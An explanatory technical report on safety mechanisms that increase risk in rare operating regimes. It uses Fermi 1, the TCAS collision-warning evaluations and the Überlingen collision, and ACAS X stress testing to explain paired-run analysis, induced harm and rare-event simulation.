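# Finding safety mechanisms that increase risk in rare conditions in learned control systems

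## What it means for a safety mechanism to invert

A safety mechanism is a function that engineers add to a system to reduce harm, such as a warning, a fault monitor, an interlock that blocks dangerous commands, or a fallback that stops a vehicle when normal operation is no longer safe. A good mechanism lowers the average accident rate, sometimes by a large factor, but can still raise the risk under particular conditions. A collision warning that prevents most mid-air collisions can steer two aircraft together in an unusual encounter. An automated car that pulls over after a crash, which is usually sensible, can drag a pedestrian trapped underneath it. Aviation engineers use the term "induced" for collisions that a warning system causes. This report uses "inversion" for the broader effect, in which a mechanism makes a whole class of conditions more dangerous, because industries have no settled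 name for it.

Inversions are much older than machine learning, but they are harder to find when engineers have trained part of a system on data instead of writing all of it by hand. A 1966 reactor accident illustrates the basic idea with a simple mechanism, a sheet of metal.

### The loose plate at Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a fast breeder reactor in Michigan, cooled by liquid sodium that entered at the bottom of the reactor vessel and flowed up through the fuel. *Fermi*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page on the site, gives the official account. In October 1966, while operators were raising the power, a zirconium plate at the bottom of the vessel came loose and blocked the sodium flow to some of the fuel subassemblies. Two of them started to melt. Radiation monitors set off alarms, and the operators shut the reactor down manually, with no abnormal release to the environment. The reactor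 restarted three years and nine months later.

The plate was a safety feature. In *Meltdown Proof*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Lochbaum (2013) explained that the builders added zirconium liners late in the plant's construction in case all sodium flow through the core stopped and the fuel melted and fell onto a cone-shaped steel flow guide below. Zirconium has a higher melting point than the steel, and the liners were supposed to spread the molten fuel out so that it could cool. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2022) describes a similar purpose and dates the installation to 1959. Both say that about 97 percent of the flow was blocked, which Lochbaum attributes to calculations and laboratory experiments done after the event.

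Nobody saw the plate block the flow, so the causal account is a reconstruction, though a good one. Costello (1968), in *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, reported that the object recovered from under the core was one of six plates, each about a millimetre thick and fastened by three screws. Flow tests in a mock-up "reasonably confirmed" that the plate could have starved the two damaged subassemblies of coolant. The plant's engineers considered nailing down the other five plates but planned to remove them instead. According to Lochbaum, engineers later concluded that the accident the plates were installed for, a complete loss of flow, was impossible.

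### Do safety devices make accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued from cases like these that precautions make a system more complex, and that the added complexity may help create new categories of accident. A 1985 review of the book in the Columbia Journal of Environmental Law explains the reasoning. High-risk systems are "tightly coupled", which means that a breakdown in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Parts will sometimes fail, and some failures will combine in ways the designers never considered. Perrow called the result a system accident, an "unanticipated interaction of multiple failures". More backup equipment cannot rule out such accidents, because the backup may not work, the accident may be too big for it, and designers build safety systems only for the emergencies they have thought of.

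Those last reasons explain why a safety device might fail to help. The criticism of the device at Fermi 1 is stronger, because that device caused the damage. A safety device can cause an accident only if it introduces a new interaction, as a plate does when it can break off upstream of the fuel.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept Perrow's point about added devices and cite Fermi 1 as support. (They also write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but the NRC's records show that it restarted.) They object that Perrow considers only one way of making a system safer, which is redundancy in the form of duplicate parts and extra protective layers. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, loosen the coupling between parts or simplify the design, and several of these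 make the system less complex. They add that engineers can guard against accidents they haven't foreseen, for example by providing lifeboats, which are useful whatever causes a ship to sink.

Fermi 1 fits Perrow's theory a little awkwardly. A screwed-on metal plate is about as simple as a safety device can be, and its failure was not hard to imagine. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, argues that reviewers of the design change could have prevented the meltdown by asking what would happen if the liner broke loose. Perrow's argument is a reason to expect that some safety devices will do harm, but it doesn't show which devices will, under what conditions, or whether the harm outweighs the good. To find out, one has to compare the system with and without the device, and that comparison needs some definitions.

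### Regimes and the quantity D(c)

A *learned controller* is a control system in which engineers have trained some part of the path from observation to action, either on data or by reinforcement (trial and error against a numerical reward). This includes a car that recognises pedestrians with a trained neural network but brakes according to rules that a programmer wrote. The safety mechanism may also be learned or hand-written, and an inversion can occur even when the learned part is not at fault.

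An *operating regime* is a set of conditions that an analyst treats as one class. The conditions can concern the environment, the state of the system and the demand on it: a wet road at night, say, with one camera dirty and a cyclist crossing. For a regime $c$, define

$$D(c) = P(\text{harm} \mid c, \text{mechanism on}) - P(\text{harm} \mid c, \text{mechanism off}).$$

The mechanism makes that regime safer if $D(c)$ is below zero, and the regime is an *inversion* if $D(c)$ is above zero. Dividing the first probability by the second, instead of subtracting, gives the *risk ratio*, which is above 1 in an inverted regime. Where harms differ in severity, expected harm should replace the probability, because a mechanism that prevents ten dented bumpers but causes one death lowers the probability of harm while making the overall outcome worse.

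Two choices are implicit in this formula, and one is what "off" means. With automatic emergency braking off, a car might not brake at all, or an attentive human might brake a second later. $D(c)$ can change sign between those baselines, so an analyst has to state which one applies.

The analyst must also choose where to draw the regimes. If they are narrow enough, a single accident can count as an inverted regime, and if they are broad enough, every inversion can disappear into an average. The definition is therefore useful only if the analyst describes each regime by conditions that hold before the mechanism acts and that could recur. "Encounters in which the other aircraft levels off late" is a regime, but "encounters in which the warning caused a collision" is not, because it is defined by the outcome.

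At Fermi 1, the inverted regime was ordinary operation. While the sodium pumps were running, there was no molten fuel for the liners to catch, so any chance of a plate coming loose made $D(c)$ positive. The liners could help only in a regime that, on Lochbaum's account, could not occur. The collision warning and the pull-over manoeuvre instead help in common conditions and invert in unusual ones. That pattern is harder to notice because people regularly see the mechanism work.

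### Unresolved harm, induced harm and inversion

Suppose a car with automatic braking hits someone. The braking system may have failed to prevent the collision, or it may have caused it. The accident looks similar either way, so distinguishing the two requires knowing what would have happened with the system off. In simulation, an engineer can find out with a *paired run*, which runs the same scenario twice, once with the mechanism on and once with it off or replaced by a baseline. Each pair has one of four outcomes.

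- No harm either way.
- Harm only with the mechanism off. The mechanism prevented it.
- Harm both times. This is *unresolved harm*.
- Harm only with the mechanism on. This is *induced harm*.

Write $a$ for the share of pairs in a regime where the mechanism prevented harm, $u$ for the share with unresolved harm and $b$ for the share with induced harm. The probability of harm is $b + u$ with the mechanism on and $a + u$ with it off, so

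$$D(c) = (b + u) - (a + u) = b - a.$$

A safety mechanism inverts in a regime when it causes more harm there than it prevents. Harm that it fails to prevent doesn't count toward an inversion, because that harm would occur with or without the mechanism. A mechanism that misses most of what it should catch may be a waste of money, but those misses cannot make it invert.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 paired runs in one regime end in harm with the mechanism off. The mechanism prevents 80 of those harms, leaves 20 unresolved, and induces harm in 10 runs that would otherwise have been safe. Harm falls from 100 runs to 30, so $D(c)$ is −0.07 and the regime is much safer with the mechanism on, despite the induced harms. If the mechanism instead induced 90 harms, the total would rise from 100 runs to 110, and the mechanism would have inverted in this regime. Its *coverage*, the share of otherwise harmful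 events that it prevents, is 80 percent in both cases. Coverage alone, however high, therefore does not rule out an inversion.

Accident rates also show only the difference between the number of harms a mechanism prevents and the number it induces. Suppose an analyst knows that harm in some regime fell from 100 per 1,000 runs to 30, but has no paired runs with and without the mechanism. The mechanism might have prevented 70 harms and induced none, or prevented all 100 and induced 30. If all 30 remaining harms are induced, there may well be a narrower regime where the mechanism only causes harm, and analysts should look for it.

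### A worked example with two regimes

In a hypothetical system, a safety mechanism cuts the probability of harm per run by a factor of five under ordinary conditions. One run in a thousand falls in a rare regime that is dangerous even without the mechanism, and there the mechanism makes harm four times as likely.

| | Ordinary regime | Rare regime | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 0.999 | 0.001 | 1 |
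| Probability of harm, mechanism off | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.00105 |
| Probability of harm, mechanism on | 0.0002 | 0.20 | 0.00040 |
| $D(c)$ | −0.0008 | +0.15 | −0.00065 |
| Risk ratio | 0.2 | 4 | 0.38 |

The right-hand column comes from weighting each regime by its share of runs. With the mechanism on, the ordinary regime contributes 0.999 × 0.0002, or about 0.0002, and the rare regime contributes 0.001 × 0.20, which is also 0.0002. The overall risk ratio is therefore about 0.38, a reduction of more than 60 percent, but half of the remaining risk comes from one thousandth of the runs. Without the mechanism, the rare regime accounted for only about 5 percent of the risk.

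Keeping the mechanism is clearly better than scrapping it. Switching it off in the rare regime would be better still, if the system could recognise that regime in time, and would reduce the overall ratio to about 0.24. The inversion is easy to tolerate because the mechanism still lowers overall risk, but the risk is considerably higher than it would be with a mechanism that worked properly.

Ordinary testing will not find the inversion quickly. A harm in the inverted regime occurs about once in 5,000 runs, so a batch of 5,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing none. A typical batch includes about five visits to the rare regime and two harms in total, one from each regime. An engineer who sees those two harms has little reason to suspect that one of them is part of a pattern, and even less reason to suspect that the mechanism is causing it.

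Showing that the mechanism raises the risk takes even longer. Distinguishing a harm rate of 0.20 from one of 0.05, at 5 percent significance and 80 percent power, takes about 75 runs in the rare regime with the mechanism on and another 75 with it off. If one run in a thousand enters that regime, undirected testing would need roughly 150,000 runs. An engineer who already suspected the regime and could set it up in a simulator would need about 150, so nearly all of the difficulty lies in identifying the regime.

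The overall figure is also only as accurate as the assumed mix of regimes. If the rare regime made up more than about one run in 190, the same mechanism would raise total risk. Moving a fleet to a new city can change the mix by that much, even if nobody intended that change.

### Why learning makes the search harder

In a hand-written controller, a reviewer can find the line that triggers the safety mechanism and ask what happens if it triggers at a bad moment. A trained network has no such line because its behaviour depends on a large set of fitted numbers. The closest thing it has to a specification is its training data and the score it was trained to improve, and neither lists the conditions under which the network will behave strangely. Reviewers can still read the hand-written parts of the system, so it helps to identify exactly which parts those are.

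Retraining adds a second difficulty because $D(c)$ depends on both the mechanism and the controller. Retraining the controller can change both probabilities in $D(c)$ even if the mechanism stays the same, and the new controller may also get into different situations. In the invented example, suppose a retrained controller is identical within each regime but enters the rare one six times as often. The overall risk ratio rises from 0.38 to about 1.08, so a mechanism that used to remove most of the risk now adds to it. How far test results for the old controller apply to the new one therefore needs testing too.

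A fitted function returns an output for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, and good performance on familiar inputs is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar ones. Training data is thinnest in rare regimes. For example, 10,000 training runs from the invented mix would include about ten from the regime that matters. If the mechanism uses the same learned perception as the controller it protects, one perception error can cause both to fail at once.

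Unlike a human pilot, a trained controller can fly the same emergency thousands of times in a simulator, half of them with the warning off, with no memory of the other runs. This makes it easy to compare runs with and without the warning, though the results are only as good as the simulator. A trained network is opaque, but it is also a mathematical function, so engineers can sometimes prove things about it if it is small enough.

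Simulation and proof both need someone to specify which conditions to examine and what counts as harm. *Hazard analysis* is a structured search, largely on paper, for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers can begin it before any test data exists. One version, STPA, covers unsafe control actions as well as broken parts. The question Lochbaum wanted reviewers to ask about the liner is a hazard-analysis question. In *red-teaming*, a group of people tries to make the system fail, searching for rare regimes instead of waiting for one to occur.

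A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are specific reasons a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. In the invented example, the overall ratio of 0.38 is good evidence that the mechanism reduces accidents for the present mix of runs. If the safety case includes the claim that the mechanism is safe to leave on in all conditions, the ratio of 4 in the rare regime defeats that claim.

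## Aircraft collision warnings that cause near-collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Engineers at the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, wrote its rules by hand, and pilots fly the manoeuvres themselves. Although TCAS has no learned components, it is the best place to start because by the mid-1990s its evaluators were simulating encounters with and without the warning and counting the near-collisions it caused separately from those it failed to prevent.

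### How TCAS chooses an advisory

TCAS is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep two aircraft apart. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) describes how it works. Once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. TCAS also uses the reply to estimate their distance and rough bearing. It then extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates the time until the aircraft are closest. If a collision looks 20 to 48 seconds away, depending on altitude, the crew hear "traffic, traffic". At 15 to 35 seconds they get a *resolution advisory* such as "climb, climb", and a pilot should disengage the autopilot and follow it by hand.

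Advisories are always vertical, because the other aircraft's measured bearing is too inaccurate to choose between left and right. To pick a direction, the software projects one climb and one descent. Each projection assumes that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then accelerates at 0.25 g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft continues in a straight line. The software chooses the direction that leaves more vertical distance at the closest point, and then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough distance.

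If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that one crew climbs and the other descends. If both units select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower transponder identification number keeps its direction and the other switches. TCAS can later strengthen an advisory or, under narrow conditions, reverse it from climb to descend. Reversals are hazardous because only a few seconds may remain, and a pilot who reacts late can move the wrong way.

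These projections assume that the pilot will follow the advisory and that the other aircraft will keep going straight. The two inversions below come from encounters where one of these assumptions is false.

### Planned encounters

The first assumption to fail was that aircraft continue in a straight line. In an incident at Seattle, two aircraft with TCAS were approaching each other, one climbing and one descending, and both crews intended to level off with 1,000 feet between them, which is routine and safe. TCAS has no information about where a pilot intends to level off, and the straight-line paths crossed, so it advised the crews to fly through each other's altitude. One crew followed the controller's instruction and levelled off, while the other followed TCAS and flew through the first aircraft's altitude.

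Simulations showed that the crossing might have been unsafe even if both crews had followed TCAS, though engineers had first thought otherwise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to install a corrected version of the logic, 6.04a, by the end of 1994. *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 6.04a* (Drumm, 1996) describes how Drumm's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory tested it.

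An FAA program produced paired runs, and Drumm calls the run without TCAS the "planned encounter". The outcome measured was a *near mid-air collision* (NMAC), in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Her simulations set the horizontal distance to zero, so only the vertical distance mattered. Evaluators call an NMAC *resolved* if TCAS prevents it, and use *unresolved* and *induced* as in the previous section.

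The roughly two million encounters were based on radar tracks of real aircraft. MITRE had sorted the recorded encounters into 20 classes by the shape of the two flight paths and whether they crossed in altitude. The FAA's engineers then varied the climb rates, accelerations and planned separations, sometimes slightly beyond normal values, and timed the manoeuvres to be as difficult for TCAS as possible. Because this was a stress test, its percentages are not accident rates for real airspace.

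With the oldest version of the logic, 6.6 percent of the simulated Seattle encounters ended in an NMAC even though both pilots followed TCAS's instructions. The planned separation was always 1,000 feet, so there were no NMACs for TCAS to prevent, and it induced all of those that occurred. In the notation of the previous section, $a$ and $u$ are zero and $D(c)$ is +0.066, a clear inversion in an ordinary situation. With version 6.04a, the NMAC rate fell to zero. The new logic was less likely to send aircraft across each other's altitude, and it no longer contained an error that could cause TCAS to instruct a pilot to hold too low a vertical speed during a crossing.

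### The 639 near-collisions that remained

Across all 20 classes, 639 encounters ended in an NMAC with version 6.04a although both pilots responded properly; 53 were unresolved and 586 were induced. Drumm's team plotted them all and sorted them into 30 categories by flight path and apparent cause. In the seven unresolved categories, the advisory came too late, typically 7 or 8 seconds before the closest point, which left two or three seconds to manoeuvre after a five-second reaction. In the 23 induced categories, a pilot had generally just begun a manoeuvre when TCAS advised the opposite one, and the aircraft lost time changing direction.

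The figures of 586 and 53 don't show that TCAS causes more near-collisions than it prevents, because they leave out the resolved NMACs. In the class with the most induced NMACs (196), level aircraft suddenly climb or descend towards each other. The same class contained 2,416 planned NMACs, and TCAS resolved all but four, so it prevented about twelve for each one it induced. Three classes account for 436 of the 586 induced NMACs, and together they make up only about 0.1 percent of the encounters in MITRE's radar data.

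The "induced" label also depends on a sharp threshold. A review group agreed that some of the 586 would be better described as unresolved, because the aircraft would have passed only slightly more than 100 feet apart without TCAS. The smallest planned separation Drumm lists for the induced categories is 250 feet, so "slightly" may understate the distance, but two airliners 250 feet apart would still not have been safe.

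Sorting the failures also produced a reusable test. Lincoln Laboratory chose one representative encounter from each of the 30 categories and later ran them all on the next major version. Chludzinski (1999), in *Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation of TCAS II Logic Version 7*, found that it resolved 28 of the 30, or 27 with a finer altitude tracker. Her own search turned up 14 groups of induced NMACs, all of which she judged unlikely to occur or impossible to fix. (Engineers later automated much of this kind of search for ACAS X, the successor to TCAS.)

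### SA01, a reversal that comes too late

Version 6.04a could not reverse an advisory once two TCAS units had agreed on directions. Version 7 could, partly to protect a pilot who follows an advisory from one who ignores it. Chludzinski reports that a trial release sometimes reversed several times in one encounter and that most of those encounters ended in an NMAC, so the engineers limited it to one reversal. The limited logic had a different weakness, which European analysts labelled SA01. Kuchar and Drumm list four conditions that version 7 required for a reversal:

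- The aircraft with the lower identification number has to initiate it.
- The projection for the current advisory has to show too little separation.
- The projection for the reversed advisory has to show enough separation.
- The aircraft have to be at least 100 feet apart vertically.

Suppose two aircraft converge at the same altitude. TCAS tells crew A to climb and crew B to descend, but crew A follows an instruction to descend that a controller had just given them. Both aircraft now descend. If A has the lower number, its software still projects a climb that A is not flying, predicts enough separation and does not reverse the advisory. If B has the lower number, its software correctly predicts a collision, but the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically, so the last condition blocks the reversal. A variant of SA01 involves an aircraft without TCAS that happens to move in the same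 direction as the aircraft following an advisory.

This is essentially what happened over Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002, when a DHL cargo Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet collided, killing all 71 people on board. By Kuchar and Drumm's account, mistakes at the control centre had left the aircraft on a collision course at about 36,000 feet. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before he had finished speaking, TCAS told them to climb and told the DHL crew to descend. Both crews descended. The Tupolev had priority because of its lower identification number, and its software kept projecting a climb until the last few seconds. Giving the Boeing priority would probably not have helped, because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically throughout.

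TCAS appears to have induced the collision itself. The aircraft collided at 34,940 feet. Without TCAS, the DHL crew would have had no reason to leave 36,000 feet, so the Tupolev should have passed about 1,000 feet below them. This assumes that the Russian crew would have flown the same descent without any advisory. The aircraft would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, and German investigators named the Russian crew's choice to follow the controller as an immediate cause. Whether the crew should have acted differently is a separate question from whether TCAS induced the collision.

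Analysts found the weakness, SA01, before the Überlingen collision. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) write in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* that European modelling exposed it in early 2000. In January 2001, 17 months before the collision, SA01 probably contributed to a near-collision between a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 in Japan, in which people on board were injured.

### Estimating how often SA01 occurs

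*Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, by Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar, bases its frequency estimate on two events at one large European airline over 14 months. The airline flew 30,190 hours a month, so the rate was 4.7 events per million flight hours. With about 12.5 million flight hours a year in Europe, that implies about 59 events annually. Because the estimate relies on only two events, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about 7 events a year to more than 200.

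The analysts estimated that an SA01 event has a 0.46 percent chance of ending in a collision. Multiplying this by the rate of SA01 events gives about one mid-air collision in Europe every four years, well above the rate regulators accept.

*White Paper on SA01 Near Mid-Air Collision Risk Modeling* (Kuchar, Espindle and colleagues, 2008) argued that this estimate of collision risk was too high. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, had assumed that miss distances in SA01 events were spread evenly over a rectangle with sides equal to the average observed misses. But the average of evenly spread distances is half the maximum, so each side should have been twice as long, making the area four times as large. American radar data also showed that very close horizontal misses were about half as common as an even spread implies. Together these corrections reduce the estimated risk by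 a factor of at least eight. Applying them to the European figure would give one collision in roughly 30 years.

The geometric correction seems right. The adjustment for horizontal misses is less certain, because the American data covered close encounters in general, not SA01 events specifically. Neither correction removes the case for a repair, since even one collision in 30 years could kill hundreds of people.

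### The repair in version 7.1

The repair changed the two conditions that had blocked the reversal. TCAS now compares the aircraft's actual vertical speed with the advisory, and if the pilot is not complying, it projects the aircraft's actual motion instead of the expected motion. The repair also relaxed the 100-foot requirement. According to Kuchar and Drumm, together these changes would have produced a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. Version 7.1 includes this repair and replaces the spoken instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots often responded to the old wording by changing vertical speed in the wrong direction.

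Engineers measured the effect with *airspace encounter models*, because the earlier stress test did not include encounters in realistic proportions. To build a model, analysts collect thousands of hours of radar data, pick out the close encounters, and record how often each combination of speeds, geometry and manoeuvres occurs. A computer then draws random encounters from those distributions for the paired runs. The SA01 study also used a model that made the conditions in which the weakness appears more common.

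In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of that special model, the repair resulted in 46 percent fewer NMACs than version 7 when one pilot did not respond to TCAS. The reduction was only about 24 percent in the lowest altitude band, where advisories come so late that the software has little time to detect a pilot who isn't complying. In separate European simulations of the special model, the risk ratio fell from 15.9 percent to 7.2 percent.

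Those European figures mean that even the unrepaired logic prevented most NMACs in encounters chosen to expose SA01. The logic must therefore increase risk in only some of the encounters in that special model. Überlingen suggests that these are encounters where the controller's instruction to one aircraft would have been enough to separate the two, but the advisory sends the other aircraft in the same direction.

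The repair also causes some near mid-air collisions (NMACs). Kuchar and Drumm simulated encounters in which one crew does not follow its advisory. Among the encounters where the repair changed the vertical separation, it increased the separation in 92 percent, prevented an NMAC that version 7 would have allowed in 22 percent, and caused one that version 7 would have avoided in 2 percent. If every pilot followed every advisory, the repair would make flying very slightly more dangerous. Zeitlin and colleagues estimate that its benefits and harms balance at about 99 percent compliance.

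Lincoln Laboratory monitored pilots' responses to climb advisories from collision-avoidance software in the Boston area for eight months in 2005 and 2006. Only 13 percent of pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the software was designed for. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction. Some of those who moved in the opposite direction could probably see the other aircraft and had decided that the advisory was unnecessary. That decision was reasonable in many cases, but it can also start a vertical chase, in which both aircraft climb or descend together.

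Across American airspace as a whole, the improvement is very small. Espindle and colleagues simulated 500,000 encounters from a new model built on more than 24 million flight hours. Version 7.1 lowered the risk ratio from 1.61 to 1.59 percent when both pilots responded, and from 9.85 to 9.61 percent when one did not. An evaluator who looked only at those ratios could reasonably have decided the upgrade wasn't worth installing.

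### Separate limits on induced collisions

Drumm reports that international guidelines call for TCAS to resolve 90 of every 100 near mid-air collisions (NMACs) that would occur without it, and to induce no more than two for every 100. A system exactly at both limits leaves 10 NMACs unresolved and adds two, for a risk ratio of 12 percent. A system that left two unresolved and induced ten would have the same risk ratio, but it would induce five times as many NMACs as the guidelines allow.

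One objection to the stricter limit on induced harm is that induced and unresolved collisions are equally deadly. Drumm says that, given a choice, her team would rather have unresolved NMACs than induced ones, and version 6.04a made that trade in one class of encounter. Taken too far, this preference would lead to more deaths, since a change that removes one induced collision and adds two unresolved ones makes flying more dangerous.

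A better argument for the separate limit is that induced NMACs occur in encounters that would otherwise have been safe, and safe encounters don't become rarer when controllers make fewer mistakes. Suppose TCAS resolves 90 of 100 NMACs and induces two. If better traffic control cut the 100 to 10 and changed nothing else, TCAS would resolve nine and still induce two, or 20 for every 100. TCAS would then be far over the limit because traffic control had improved. For this reason, Zeitlin and colleagues also report induced NMACs per flight hour, which does not depend on how many NMACs there would be without TCAS.

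A separate limit still applies to an average, so a system can meet it even if it clearly increases risk in encounters like the one in Seattle, as long as those encounters are rare enough. Drumm's team therefore checked each of the 20 classes separately. They investigated any class in which more than 2 percent of encounters ended in near mid-air collisions (NMACs) despite proper responses, or in which the new version had more than twice as many NMACs as the oldest one.

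Whether TCAS meets the limit of two induced NMACs per 100 that would occur without it also depends on how the simulated pilots behave. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations, TCAS induced about 1.4 NMACs per billion flight hours when both pilots responded as expected. Against an assumed 300 per billion without TCAS, that is about 0.5 per 100. The induced rate was about 40 times higher, or 19 per 100, when the other pilot did not respond, and about 100 times higher, or 47 per 100, when both pilots responded slowly. The Boston data suggest that only a minority of pilots respond as expected.

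The risk ratio also depends on the encounter model. Espindle and colleagues found that between 60 and 75 percent of aircraft in American encounters were flying level, depending on altitude, compared with 35 to 55 percent in Europe. Level aircraft are easier to predict, so the same software has a lower risk ratio in the United States. Different simulations of the same model can also give different results. For version 7 with one pilot not responding, Zeitlin and colleagues give risk ratios of 42.2 percent from Lincoln Laboratory and 11.0 percent from the European team, both using the model of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and they do not reconcile the two. These models contain only two aircraft at a time, so they cannot show an advisory that steers a crew away from one aircraft and towards a third.

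Whether TCAS reduces or increases collision risk can depend on who is flying the aircraft. Lincoln Laboratory simulated TCAS on Global Hawk, a large unmanned aircraft whose pilot sits on the ground and receives each advisory after a delay. Kuchar and Drumm report that risk ratios rose sharply once the total response delay exceeded 10 to 15 seconds, especially at low altitude. With long enough delays, the aircraft could be at greater risk with TCAS than with no warning system, even though the same rules cut collision risk by a factor of about 50 when two airline crews respond as expected.

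## Searching for encounters that a newer collision avoidance system makes worse

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is the successor to TCAS. RTCA, the American organisation that publishes standards for aircraft electronics, accepted it in September 2018, after large simulations showed fewer near mid-air collisions (NMACs) with ACAS X than with TCAS. ACAS X could still fail in some encounters that TCAS handles safely, but these are hard to find because both systems rarely fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that searched for such encounters while ACAS X was still in development.

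### How ACAS X gets its advisories

TCAS follows if-then rules that engineers wrote, whereas ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of numbers. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) lists the five variables that describe an encounter in the airliner version: the altitude difference, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until the aircraft are horizontally too close, and the previous advisory. For each combination of values, the table gives an expected cost for every possible advisory, including no advisory, and the software picks the option with the lowest expected cost.

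To calculate those costs, engineers describe the encounter as a *Markov decision process*, a model in which the next state depends on the current state, the action taken and chance. They supply the probabilities. The other aircraft accelerates at random, for example, and the pilot takes a random time to respond. They also set the prices, with a large cost for an NMAC and small ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The expected cost of action $a$ in state $s$ is then

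$$Q(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $C$ is the immediate cost, $P$ is the probability of reaching each next state $s'$, and the minimum assumes the best choice from then on. *Dynamic programming* solves this equation backwards. The computer starts at the moment of a potential collision, where the cost of each state is known, then works out the costs one time step earlier, and so on. The process may need as many as 10 million states, but Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, report that it took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

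An invented example shows how the penalties affect the advice. Suppose an NMAC has a penalty of 1 and an advisory has a penalty of 0.01. If the chance of an NMAC is 3 percent with no advisory and 1 percent with "climb", the expected penalty is 0.03 for staying silent and 0.02 for the advisory, so ACAS X tells the crew to climb. If the chances are 0.5 and 0.1 percent, the expected penalties are 0.005 and 0.011, so ACAS X stays silent and checks again a second later. The table therefore allows a little extra risk in exchange for fewer alerts.

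Waiting can also be safer than acting immediately. In a simplified version of the table, Kochenderfer and colleagues found a notch, a region where the two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude and the best action is to wait a second or two until it is clearer which one will end up higher. TCAS has no such delay, and the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

ACAS X is a borderline case of a learned controller. Its table is calculated directly from a model that people specified, although reinforcement learning can solve the same kind of decision process by trial and error. *ACAS X*, a web page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, is therefore only loosely right to describe the system as using machine learning. The penalties used in the calculation are closer to something learned. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer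 and Olson, 2013) describes fifteen months in which engineers produced nine versions of the logic, simulated each on recorded and model-generated encounters, and adjusted the penalties by hand or with automated optimisation.

Searching the lookup table for encounters that the newer system makes worse is about as difficult as searching a trained network. A reviewer can look up any entry, but each entry is a single number summarizing a vast number of possible futures, and no line of code shows the reasoning behind it. Anything left out of the model is also missing from the table. The 2012 version issued over a third more advisories than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, because the engineers had not modelled those approaches.

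### Monte Carlo and importance sampling

The obvious way to find bad encounters is to simulate a great many and see which ones end badly. This is *Monte Carlo* simulation. If $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are encounters drawn from a realistic encounter model $p$, and $F$ is the set of encounters that end in an NMAC, the estimated NMAC probability is just the fraction that fail:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}.$$

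A direct Monte Carlo estimate from $N$ simulated encounters has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{NP}$, where $P$ is the true probability of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), so its precision depends almost entirely on the number of failures observed. Katz and colleagues give the example of an NMAC probability of one in a billion, which would take billions of simulated encounters to estimate. A relative error of 10 percent would take about 100 billion.

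*Importance sampling* draws encounters from a different distribution, $q$, which produces dangerous ones more often, and then corrects for the bias by weighting each result:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in F\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}, \qquad x_i \sim q.$$

An encounter that is 500 times more likely under $q$ than under $p$ gets a weight of 1/500. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ can produce every failure that $p$ can.

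In the invented system from the first section, the rare regime makes up one run in a thousand and has a harm probability of 0.20 with the mechanism on. Ordinary runs have a harm probability of 0.0002. If an engineer simulates 10,000 runs and draws half of them from the rare regime, those 5,000 rare runs produce about 1,000 harms. Each harm has a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, so together they add up to about 2. The 5,000 ordinary runs produce about one harm, with a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2. Dividing the total of 4 by 10,000 gives 0.0004, the correct overall probability of harm.

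The engineer now knows the rare regime's contribution to within about 3 percent. The overall estimate is no more precise than before, because its ordinary half still depends on a single harm. A biased sample helps with the failures it is biased towards, so the engineer has to know roughly where those failures occur. The *cross-entropy method* helps by adjusting $q$ over several rounds, using each round's results to move the next round's samples closer to failure.

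With paired runs, we can estimate $D$, the change in risk that the mechanism causes, by using the difference in harm (mechanism on minus mechanism off) in place of the indicator in the formula. This is a good way to measure an inversion once somebody suspects where it is.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for failures, preferably likely ones, without estimating the overall probability of failure. It prefers likely failures because almost any system will fail under extreme enough conditions. For example, an oncoming car could swerve into your lane at the last moment, but a list of such crashes would be of little use to a car designer.

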